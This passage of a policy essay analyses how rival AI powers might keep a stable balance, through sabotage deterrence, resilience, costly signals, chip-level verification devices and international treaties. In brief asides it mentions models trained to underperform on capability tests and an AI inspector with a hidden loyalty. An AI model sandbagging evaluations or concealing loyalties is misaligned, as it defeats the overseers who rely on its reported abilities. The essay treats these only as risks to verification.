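Wildeford and Delaney also question the premise that superintelligence would bring world domination. They observe that from 2022 to 2025 China stayed only about six months behind the United States, that a country which falls behind might steal the leader's model, and that nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to retaliate. If they are right, no state needs to sabotage another to stay independent.

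Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could break the pattern of small gaps, and that the leading companies are planning for one. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They say states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

This reply half succeeds. MAIM depends on governments fearing a decisive lead, which they can do whether or not one is possible, but they must fear it enough to risk war with a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that a government would need to be very confident in both the theory and its reading of the rival's progress, and that officials may never be that confident. Hendrycks and Khoja think analysts in both countries already understand the stakes. Mazarr, writing later, sees little sign of that understanding in behaviour. He finds that American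 officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly view the contest as gradual.

### Attacks that come too early

Unlike Wildeford and Delaney, who fear that governments would do too little, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that they would do too much. The three, who all work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that nobody could say when a rival's project had become truly dangerous, so each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and a misreading could start a war. They call the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

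More AI powers could make this worse. If three rivals each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a bid, at least one would succeed seven times in eight, which is good for deterrence. But any of them could also attack alone, so in practice the most nervous power would set the red line for all. Russia is the obvious candidate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

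Their answer to Rehman and colleagues is again that the danger comes from the race, not from MAIM, and it is more convincing here. If governments already intend to stop a rival's superintelligence by any means available, then talks, warnings and a plan for escalation that begins with mild measures are better than improvising in a crisis. If they have no such intention, a public doctrine of preventive attack could give them the idea and could frighten rivals who had felt safe. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on what governments would do without MAIM, and Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree about that.

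The reply is also more convincing for the lowest levels of escalation than for the highest. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that sabotage can itself be deterred, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

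### Why a state would halt

Rehman and colleagues also raise a simpler problem. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well take the risk.

A little algebra, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Let G be the value of dominance and s the chance that sabotage stops the bid. Let k be whatever a failed bid costs on top of the lost programme, and r whatever the state gains by halting, such as a rival's agreement to halt as well. Bidding looks worthwhile when

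$$(1-s)\,G \;>\; s\,k + r$$

If k and r are both zero, as in the objection, a bid is worth making unless sabotage is certain to work. With dominance worth 100 and sabotage succeeding nine times in ten, the left side is 10. If a failed bid brings an extra loss of 5 and a mutual halt is worth 6, the right side is 10.5, so the state narrowly prefers to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply partly by lowering the goal. They argue that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence, because a state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to talk. That may be true, but MAIM would not have deterred such a state, only slowed it and exposed its aims. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in practice no state would persist against such a robust response, which assumes that s, k and r in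 the inequality are large.

The value of s is open to doubt. Abecassis argues that sabotage mostly delays a project, since developers can restore a saved model and rebuild what they have lost. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the strategy games on AI that Abecassis had seen, players often sabotaged one another's projects, but not even physical strikes stopped AI development. A delayed state can also try again. If each attempt fails nine times in ten, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 41 per cent.

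Raising k means threatening the rival's other assets or its people. Abecassis calls this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, where the attempt fails. Punishment is more likely than denial to lead to war, so the safest way to strengthen the regime is to raise r, the reward for halting. A state that stops because its rival has provably stopped too is no worse off against that rival, and it avoids the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. This objection is therefore the most damaging one to MAIM as a system of threats alone, and the best argument for Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence should grow into verified agreements.

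### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Wildeford and Delaney called firing missiles at a data centre "beyond the pale", and Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that such norms would adapt. They did so quickly in 2026, though not for the reasons MAIM's supporters had in mind. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports one result of the war between the United States and Iran. That war also undermines the comparison Hendrycks and Khoja drew a year earlier, since force against Iran's nuclear programme no longer looks like an example of contained prevention.

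In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The attacks were retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reported that the second strike in two days hit Russia's largest data centre, a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, and knocked several parts of it offline. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) described disruption to key services. The military historian OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to treat data centres as legitimate targets from now on, even in conflicts short of war.

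These attacks support the claim that large data centres are hard to protect. They also show that a country without nuclear weapons can hit valuable computing sites inside a nuclear power. But the two countries had already been at war for years, so Ukraine was not risking a new war by attacking. It also was not interrupting a bid for superintelligence. Nobody has yet tested whether China or the United States would attack the other's data centres in peacetime, or whether the victim would accept it.

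The attacks may even weaken MAIM in the long run. Governments and companies that see data centres burning will want to protect their own, and the Council on Foreign Relations' article recommends steps to reduce the risk. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) had already proposed making American AI more resilient rather than leaving it exposed.

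### Staying vulnerable for decades

MAIM would first have to come into being. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they imply that MAIM is more likely to fail than to hold, even though each step is fairly plausible.

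If such a regime did emerge, each side would be constantly tempted to harden its facilities in secret, and each would have reason to suspect the other of doing so. While both stay exposed to sabotage, each can stop the other. If only one hardens, it can bid for dominance while its rival remains open to attack. If both harden, neither can stop the other by sabotage, and the race resumes with less visibility than before. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might choose this course openly, by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination, and it would preserve the chance of an American victory.

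The best protection against cheating is that large fortifications are slow to build. A rival that noticed an enormous underground data centre under construction would have years to protest, threaten or interfere. Software defences are harder to limit, because the measures that keep out a hostile government also keep out thieves and terrorists, and no company will want to explain to its customers why it left its systems vulnerable. Delaney accepts that a supporter of MAIM might have to advise laboratories against the highest level of cybersecurity. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop dangerous AI from spreading to terrorists and rogue states. A laboratory would have to be secure enough to keep out these groups but weak enough for a superpower to get in, and that may become very difficult as AI makes skilled hacking easier.

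Better security would also block the milder forms of attack first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, "a dangerously unstable situation". Governments would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Technical progress could undermine the regime even if nobody cheated. If developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips, or on chips scattered over many places, rivals will have no obvious target. The reader who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated to preserve stability, and could threaten any project that went underground. Such an agreement would need checks on where the chips are and what they are doing. Delaney thinks that whether MAIM could last for years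 or decades depends above all on such verification, because a state that can't confirm its rival's compliance has reason to defect first.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the standoff will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues did not mean it to last for decades, and a few years is much more realistic. If each year brought a 5 per cent chance that one side found a way to hide or harden its work, the standoff would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years and only a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. The powers would have to set up the inspections needed for the new regime in those early years, while their laboratories were still easy to spy on and the milder forms of sabotage still worked.

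## The view that restraint and resilience can hold the balance

A government might attack a rival's AI programme because it fears being conquered. MAIM, with its threats of mutual sabotage, relies on that fear, and some of its critics would rather reduce that fear. They argue that a balance is more likely to last if each power has good reason to think the others won't use AI to destroy it, and if each could survive a severe attack.

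### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, but doubts that promises would be enough because the two governments trust each other so little. Mazarr therefore wants the United States to gather much better intelligence on AI abroad and, above all, to make itself resilient. It would also keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, since a state that thinks it is losing may act desperately.

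The United States would disperse, hide, harden and defend its AI sites and build spare capacity, so that no surprise attack could knock out American AI. It would also make society as a whole more resilient by strengthening cybersecurity, training the public and planning how to run essential services when some systems have failed. Mazarr expects AI to cause a long series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist's new pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Few of them would come from another great power, so threatening China's data centres would do little to prevent them.

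Mazarr calls the result Resilient Equilibrium and compares it to Mutual Assured Destruction, because an attacker that can't prevent retaliation has little to gain from moving first.

The proposal depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Discoveries need testing and factories need time to make new products, so even a brilliant AI would take years to change the balance of power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence can lose. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no player, however intelligent, can win more than a third of the rounds on average against someone who chooses at random.

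But uneven progress is less reassuring than Mazarr suggests, because a power could dominate its rivals without leading in every field. If AI helped it find enemy submarines and disable enemy missiles, slow progress in biology would do little to protect those rivals.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to prevent disaster whatever course AI takes, and it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to keep working through a conflict. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly, before those weapons made aggression tempting. Similarly, a country whose nuclear force can ride out an attack does not have to launch on a warning that may be false.

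An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the measures in Frelinger and Mueller's plan as hardening, redundancy, dispersal, protection for personnel, a new rapid-response agency and a national intelligence centre for AI. It finds the plan contradictory because they criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet their own strategy needs early warning of dangerous uses of AI.

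The contradiction is smaller than it looks. A new weapon usually needs testing and production, which spies can observe more easily than a better algorithm, although a cyberweapon may give no such warning. Mistakes are also less dangerous under Rideout. A government that misjudges a threat might waste money on a countermeasure, whereas under MAIM it might start a war.

### When a frightened state would attack

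A simple model shows what restraint and resilience each contribute. It extends one in Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to destroy the state, a loss of L. A preventive war would cost c and would stop the rival with probability s. (Patell and Guest assume that it always would.) Waiting has an expected cost of pL, and attacking has an expected cost of c + (1 − s)pL, so the state does better by attacking only if

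$$s\,p\,L > c$$

If the rival shows restraint, p falls, and if it hardens its AI sites, s falls. If the frightened state becomes more resilient, it has less to lose, so L falls. A secure ability to retaliate raises c for anyone considering an attack.

If L is 100, c is 10 and an attack is certain to work, the state attacks once p is above 10 per cent. If hardening halves the chance that the attack works, the state can tolerate a p of 20 per cent. If resilience also halves the state's loss, it can tolerate 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how several modest measures can combine to give a large margin of safety.

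### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI made this easy. They call an attack on a country's survival "trampling". *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, uses "restraint" for a broader foreign policy of fewer military commitments and more diplomacy and trade. On that view, a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it was large enough to endanger the United States itself. This attitude would also help keep a balance stable, because it would take a larger lead to provoke an attack.

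Saying "we will not trample you" costs nothing, and an aggressive government would say it too. A costly signal is an action whose cost either tells others something about a state's intentions or changes the state's own incentives. Patell and Guest describe four kinds:

- Tying hands: the state pays only if it later breaks its word. A leader who makes a public promise risks losing the trust of voters and allies.
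- Sunk costs: the state pays at once, whatever it does later, as when it spends money on research into making AI systems follow rules.
- Installment costs: the state pays in the future, again whatever it does, as when it commits itself to funding that research every year.
- Reducible costs: the state pays now but recovers the cost if it keeps its word. It might place valuable assets in escrow, meaning that a third party holds them as a deposit.

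Their model shows why the differences matter. First, the United States sends a signal of size m. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would reduce each side's payoff by c. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Dominance is worth G to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The table shows an aggressive government's payoff from each choice.

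| Kind of signal | If it tramples its rival | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | G − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | G − m | −m |
| Installment cost | G − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | G − m | 0 |

With sunk and installment costs, m appears in both columns and cancels out, so the government prefers to trample however much it has paid. With the other two kinds, it holds back if m is at least as large as G. Suppose dominance is worth 50 and war costs 10. A public promise that would cost 60 to break is enough to stop an aggressive government. Spending 60 in advance would not stop it, and even a restrained government would refuse to spend that much to avoid a war that costs 10.

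In this basic version of the model, no signal reveals whether a government is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive government expects to gain so much by waiting that it has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war, so it copies any signal a restrained government would send. A large enough penalty still keeps the peace, because the rival no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces.

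### Why today's promise may not last

AI worsens two familiar difficulties with promises, the first of which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A signal has to influence a state that may later be far stronger and richer, so a penalty that looks enormous now could look trivial by then. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but they might be unable to punish a state that had come to dominate them.

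RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile, because a state that cheats today can lose tomorrow's benefits. A decisive strategic advantage could remove that incentive by turning the repeated game back into a single round.

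The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In these models, a state's "type" is its hidden character, here how much it would want to trample its rivals. A sincere government may lose the next election, or its leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. If p is now the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, Patell and Guest's rival stays at peace only if

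$$p \le \frac{c}{L}$$

With c at 10 and L at 100, the limit is again 10 per cent. If the government has a 3 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk is about 9 per cent after three years and 11 per cent after four, so a promise that was good enough at the start of a presidential term may not be by the end. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because it gives rivals fresh evidence about what the government wants.

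### Removing the ability to dominate

A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes trampling very difficult or impossible later, whoever is in charge. A country could build AI systems that can't do what trampling requires, such as design decisive weapons, or that refuse to do it even if the country's own government orders them to. Either guarantee would largely solve both problems if rivals could believe it.

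They would have several reasons for doubt. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. An AI system that is harmless in itself could still contribute to scientific research that leads to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Each generation would therefore have to pass the guarantee on to the next, and people might then be unable to correct a system whose goals turned out to be bad. Patell and Guest point out that the same technique could lock in malicious principles.

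A guarantee could apply to weapons instead. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Telling an attack from a trick would be hard for a machine, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. But rivals would still need to check that the country giving the guarantee had few ordinary missiles left.

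### Three promises and how to check them

The United States could have its AI developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. A rival could read the published document and test the public model, but it couldn't tell whether the armed forces had a different version. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply undo training that makes it refuse requests. A thorough check would require testing the models the government uses and tracking American compute closely enough to rule out a secret one. Without such a check, the specification is only a modest signal of intent.

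Congress could also make it harder for a president to order a first strike. Presidents have ordered air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran without its prior approval. A new law could require consultation before any first strike, including one with non-nuclear AI weapons, and tighten the rules on secret operations. Rivals could easily read the law, but would find it much harder to check whether a president obeyed it when acting in secret. The law would also need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might have missed an AI-run first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

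More ambitiously, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it acted aggressively against a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Inspectors could count the chips there, which is much easier than judging a model's intentions, but they would also need to know how many the United States had kept at home. An aggressive United States might try to recover the chips by force, but it would then have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. The host's other enemies could also target the chips, as the 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf showed.

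This arrangement comes closest to what the model requires, because the United States would lose something valuable only if it broke its promise. It is also the least likely of the three. Patell and Guest think the United States would almost certainly refuse to give up so much sovereignty today, and are not sure it should agree.

### Reassuring a rival that is unsure

Patell and Guest concede that credible restraint is very hard if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to trample them. But they argue, more optimistically, that rivals are probably unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would abuse it.

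Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50, 40 and 50 per cent. The overall danger is then 10 per cent, the limit in the earlier example. If restraint measures reduce the last figure to 30 per cent, the danger falls to 6 per cent. If the rival instead puts the first two chances at 100 per cent, the same measures reduce the danger only from 50 to 30 per cent. A rival that expects to catch up would also need reassurance only until it does.

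Some evidence suggests that China is unsure. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical about where large language models can lead. But this uncertainty could disappear quickly after an impressive breakthrough, when reassurance would matter most. Governments that want to use restraint therefore need to start early, while small measures can still make a difference.

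### When resilience looks like a breakout

Hardened data centres could also protect a bid for dominance, which is why MAIM's supporters want to limit them. In the earlier example, a state threatened with sabotage narrowly preferred to halt its bid. If hardening cuts the chance that sabotage works from nine in ten to one in two, the expected gain from a bid rises from 10 to 50, and the state has a strong reason to go ahead. Its rivals can make the same calculation and may attack before the hardening is finished, even if they would otherwise have waited. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a breakout.

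Mazarr's best answer is that a gradual transition has no single moment when a protected data centre could deliver dominance. But Mazarr also recommends that the United States be open about its intentions while hiding its AI sites, and does not explain how China could tell secrecy meant to protect those sites from secrecy that precedes a breakout. Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that their strategy is not meant to win the race. By Patell and Guest's standards, this statement gives rivals little reason for trust, because a government planning a breakout could say the same.

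Patell and Guest recognise a similar danger in their own proposals. Stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes, for instance, might lead rivals to think that AI weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the risk is worth taking, because such a reform would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was coming. Their argument is convincing for a change in the rules, but much less so for a large underground data centre.

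A country can avoid much of the problem by choosing what to protect. Backup power for hospitals and better defences for water systems reduce the harm an attack could do, without preventing anyone from interrupting a dangerous AI project. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a less clear case. These centres would run finished models for national security and emergency response, using strict partitions and one-way data links to stop a hostile state from stealing or manipulating the models. Protecting them looks less threatening than protecting training sites. But an intelligence recursion would need to run huge numbers of AI researchers as well as train their successors, so rivals would want to know how large the centres were and what they were doing.

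Resilience may also fail if a rival's AI improves itself fast enough. *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that a country might survive every attack and still fall so far behind that it had only postponed its defeat. Protecting power stations would then preserve the balance only if the country also had time to catch up or a nuclear arsenal that still worked.

### Unequal resilience

A difference in resilience can change the balance. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete over what remains of AI's benefits after accidents, misuse and disruption, and that a modest advantage in handling these could compound until it was decisive. Suppose AI would add 5 per cent a year to two equal economies, but accidents reduced that by 1 percentage point in one and 2 in the other. After 30 years the first economy would be about a third larger. This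 shift seems much less dangerous than a sudden lead in weapons, because it is slow and rivals could catch up by copying the more resilient country. The possible advantage also gives governments a selfish reason to become resilient, even if they care little about stability.

The United States does not yet have the resilience that Mazarr wants. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is quickly becoming essential to American critical infrastructure and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks.

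Advice to reassure rivals also competes with advice to gain an advantage over them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a later RAND strategy called Freedom of Action. It would prepare society for disruption and develop ways to verify agreements, but its stated aims include securing American geopolitical advantage. CNAS (2026), another Washington research organisation, recommends diplomatic channels with China about AI. In the same list, it recommends that officials rehearse when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

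## The view that inspection and shared institutions can hold the balance

Governments have little reason to trust a rival's promise of restraint if nobody can check it, and those that rely on sabotage or resilience still have to guess what their rivals are building. Some writers therefore want the AI powers to agree on limits and inspect one another. To last, such a regime would have to count AI chips, check how their owners use them, look for hidden projects, judge whether anyone has broken the rules, respond in proportion to the violation, and revise the limits as the technology changes.

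### What inspectors can see and what escapes them

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. A few plants make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for memory and lithography machines, as Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Chips already in use are harder to find. Smuggled chips leave few records, armed forces may refuse to say what they keep at secret sites, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips in advance.

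A census would still find most of the world's AI computing power, because most of it is in a fairly small number of large data centres. But a small fraction could be enough for a secret project. The largest known data centre has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). One per cent of that is 15,000 chips, which is within Barnett's estimate of the 10,000 to 100,000 needed to train a leading model.

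Inspectors also have to tell training from inference (running a finished model) without learning the owner's secrets. Barnett finds that the tools for this are still mostly prototypes and would have to withstand attacks by states. If nobody trusted the tools, the powers could switch their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that no electricity was flowing. That would work, but the powers would lose the economic benefits of their existing models.

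Intervening during training works much better than intervening at inference, because a few chips can run a model that took many thousands to train. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. So the regime has to act before the model is finished, when nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do.

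A hidden project could spread its training over many sites, each too small to require monitoring. Inspectors could respond by lowering the permitted size of an unmonitored site, limiting its memory, or asking internet companies to look for unusual data flows. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to help by looking for unexplained buildings and sudden changes in the habits of a rival's AI researchers. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so recruiting them secretly would be hard, though this obstacle shrinks as AI systems take over the research.

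Judging whether a violation has occurred is difficult even with good evidence. If a government reports losing 2,000 chips in transit, it may be telling the truth, or it may have moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. The government could then show good faith by asking the regime to cancel the missing chips' licences. Cancelling them is also a more proportionate response than a missile strike, since it disables the suspect chips and harms nobody.

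### A chip with a built-in inspector

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose doing much of this work inside the hardware. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor, which would have access to all the data going in and out. The processor could count the AI chip's operations and sign a statement about them with a secret key. Thousands of devices could combine their statements to prove, for instance, that a model's training had stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

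Rivals would have to trust the device, so its design would be open to everyone. If that wasn't enough, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and the AI chip would work only if the two processors agreed. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. These checks are much better at protecting a limit on training than at preventing theft, because a large secret training run would need many compromised devices, while stealing a model's weights might need only one.

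The devices could report what their owners do and leave governments to respond, or they could refuse to carry out forbidden work. A rule inside the chip binds a government that later changes its mind, so it partly solves the commitment problem. But it could also fail in a worse way than reporting, because a state that secretly found a flaw and escaped the rules could refuse to approve any change that would free the others. For a while, it would be the only power able to race. Under an agreement based on reporting, the others could start racing as soon as they noticed. Aarne and Petrie therefore think reporting is probably more stable, unless a few hours of cheating would be enough to win.

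In the simplest version, every major power would have to sign each update to the rules, and each update would expire after about three months. If the powers couldn't agree on a new one, a majority could extend the old one, so that no single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring unanimity protects each power from rules aimed at it, but it also means that a new restriction can't take effect until the power least worried about the danger agrees to it.

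These devices are the closest thing so far to a machine that enforces a treaty. They can enforce limits only on what a program can measure, such as the number of operations in a training run. They cannot reliably tell whether a calculation is dangerous, because that often depends on what someone does with the result. An AI inspector of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues suggest might judge such cases better. But rivals would find it harder to check than a simple rule, which they can read line by line, because nobody can yet read an AI system's goals from its weights. For now it would be safer to let such a system advise human judges than to give it control of the chips, where a mistake or a hidden loyalty could decide the contest.

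### Guaranteeing the balance or only sovereignty

The powers could give one another what Aarne and Petrie call a balance-of-power guarantee by capping either the compute that goes into each model or each country's total stock of data-centre chips. They could cap measured capabilities instead, but developers might train their models to do badly on the tests.

The leader could also share its best model. The guarantee processors would let another country run the model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. Or each power could have a veto over the others' largest training runs. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a gentler form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a lagging power could demand a slowdown or a share of the technology without sabotaging anything.

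Equal caps on training compute would not guarantee equal results. Suppose two powers train under the same cap, but one makes its algorithms five times as efficient each year and the other three times. After three years, the first would get (5/3)³, or about 4.6 times, as much out of the same compute. If AI systems speed up research, the power with more chips to run them might also find better algorithms sooner.

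Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could still pull ahead, but it might agree not to build missile defences that would defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or let them verify that its autonomous weapons will act only in defence. The leader gives up much less this way, since it keeps most of the economic gains. But the guarantee is harder to verify over the long run, because a new technology could undermine nuclear deterrence in a way nobody had foreseen. To rule that out, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system.

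Timing also favours the leader. A lagging state that accepts a sovereignty guarantee may discover the gap in it only when it is too weak to bargain for anything better. It therefore has reason to insist early on a balance-of-power guarantee, while the leader would rather offer a sovereignty guarantee. A veto over the largest training runs looks like the most promising compromise, because it protects the lagging state without requiring anyone to list every dangerous technology in advance.

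### A body that holds the compute

The powers could go further and let an international body hold most of the chips. Members would move their most powerful computing into a few sites that the body supervises, and nobody could train the most advanced models anywhere else. Members would use the finished models for approved purposes over monitored connections, and share any technology the models produced.

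The European Coal and Steel Community is a partial precedent. France, West Germany and four neighbours created it in the early 1950s to manage industries that had supplied their wars. Its executive was strong, but national ministers had to approve some of the executive's decisions, and an assembly could dismiss the executive. A body for AI could divide its powers in a similar way.

| Who acts | What they could stop | How |
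|---|---|---|
| The executive | Misuse by a member | Cuts off the best models, then all advanced models, then computing power, with a larger vote for each step |
| About 30 per cent of members | Any large cluster, including the body's own | Switch it off remotely |
| A large minority of members | The body's work on more capable AI | Vote for a pause |
| One powerful state | A body that someone has captured, or a member that has kept its chips | Attacks the site, which stands far from any city |

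An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold for switching chips off is low. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 60 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and voting to stop it. At least three will do so about 99 per cent of the time, but at least seven only 38 per cent of the time. Suppose each also has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of wanting to abuse the switch. The chance of abuse would be 40 per cent a year if any one member could use the switch alone, and about 1 per cent if it took three. Real members would not decide independently, however, and a bloc of allies with 30 per cent of the votes could threaten to switch everything off until it got what it wanted.

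The body could guard against its own dominance by using its best AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and defending against cyberattacks and new diseases. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and members would gradually get back control of some chips. But the balance among the members would last only as long as they could switch the body off, so the off-switches are the most important safeguard. They would have to work against a body that has custody of the hardware and the world's best AI. If the body learned to disable them, only military force could stop it, and most members would have none to spare. The body could then become a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

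Getting started would be the hardest part. The leading country would have to hand over much of its advantage before it knew the safeguards worked. A lagging country would find the deal more attractive, at least until it caught up.

### An inspectorate or a moratorium

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would require much less of governments. It could set safety standards, inspect laboratories and large data centres, and report violations, while the chips and models stayed under national control. Governments would still have to decide how to respond to a violation. They might well act together against a small country, but the most likely builders of a dominant AI are the powers whose agreement the agency would need.

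A moratorium treaty would be stricter about what anyone may build and would leave less to an inspector's judgement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one. The United States and China would lead its governing council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or the limits easier to evade. Violations would lead to sanctions, and members could disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

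The treaty would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, a low limit given that DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that to train. But it would not freeze the balance completely, because members could keep running existing models. A country with five times as many chips as another could run five times as many copies and put them to work on weapons or industry.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the treaty elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The moratorium therefore has to reach well beyond the current AI powers. An exchange of reports or a bilateral veto would not need to do so at first.

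### When self-interest sustains a moratorium

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Many critics say it never will, because each state does better by racing, whatever the others do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this claim with a model of two states, each of which either pauses or races to build a superintelligence.

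A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 1 − W, so W measures how much winning matters. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing avoids catastrophe only with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. A catastrophe costs both states C. Uncertainty about the technology is σ, and when it is small, the state that is ahead almost always wins. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state that expects its rival to pause does best to pause as well when

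$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1$$

If it expects its rival to race, it still does best to pause when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)q-1$$

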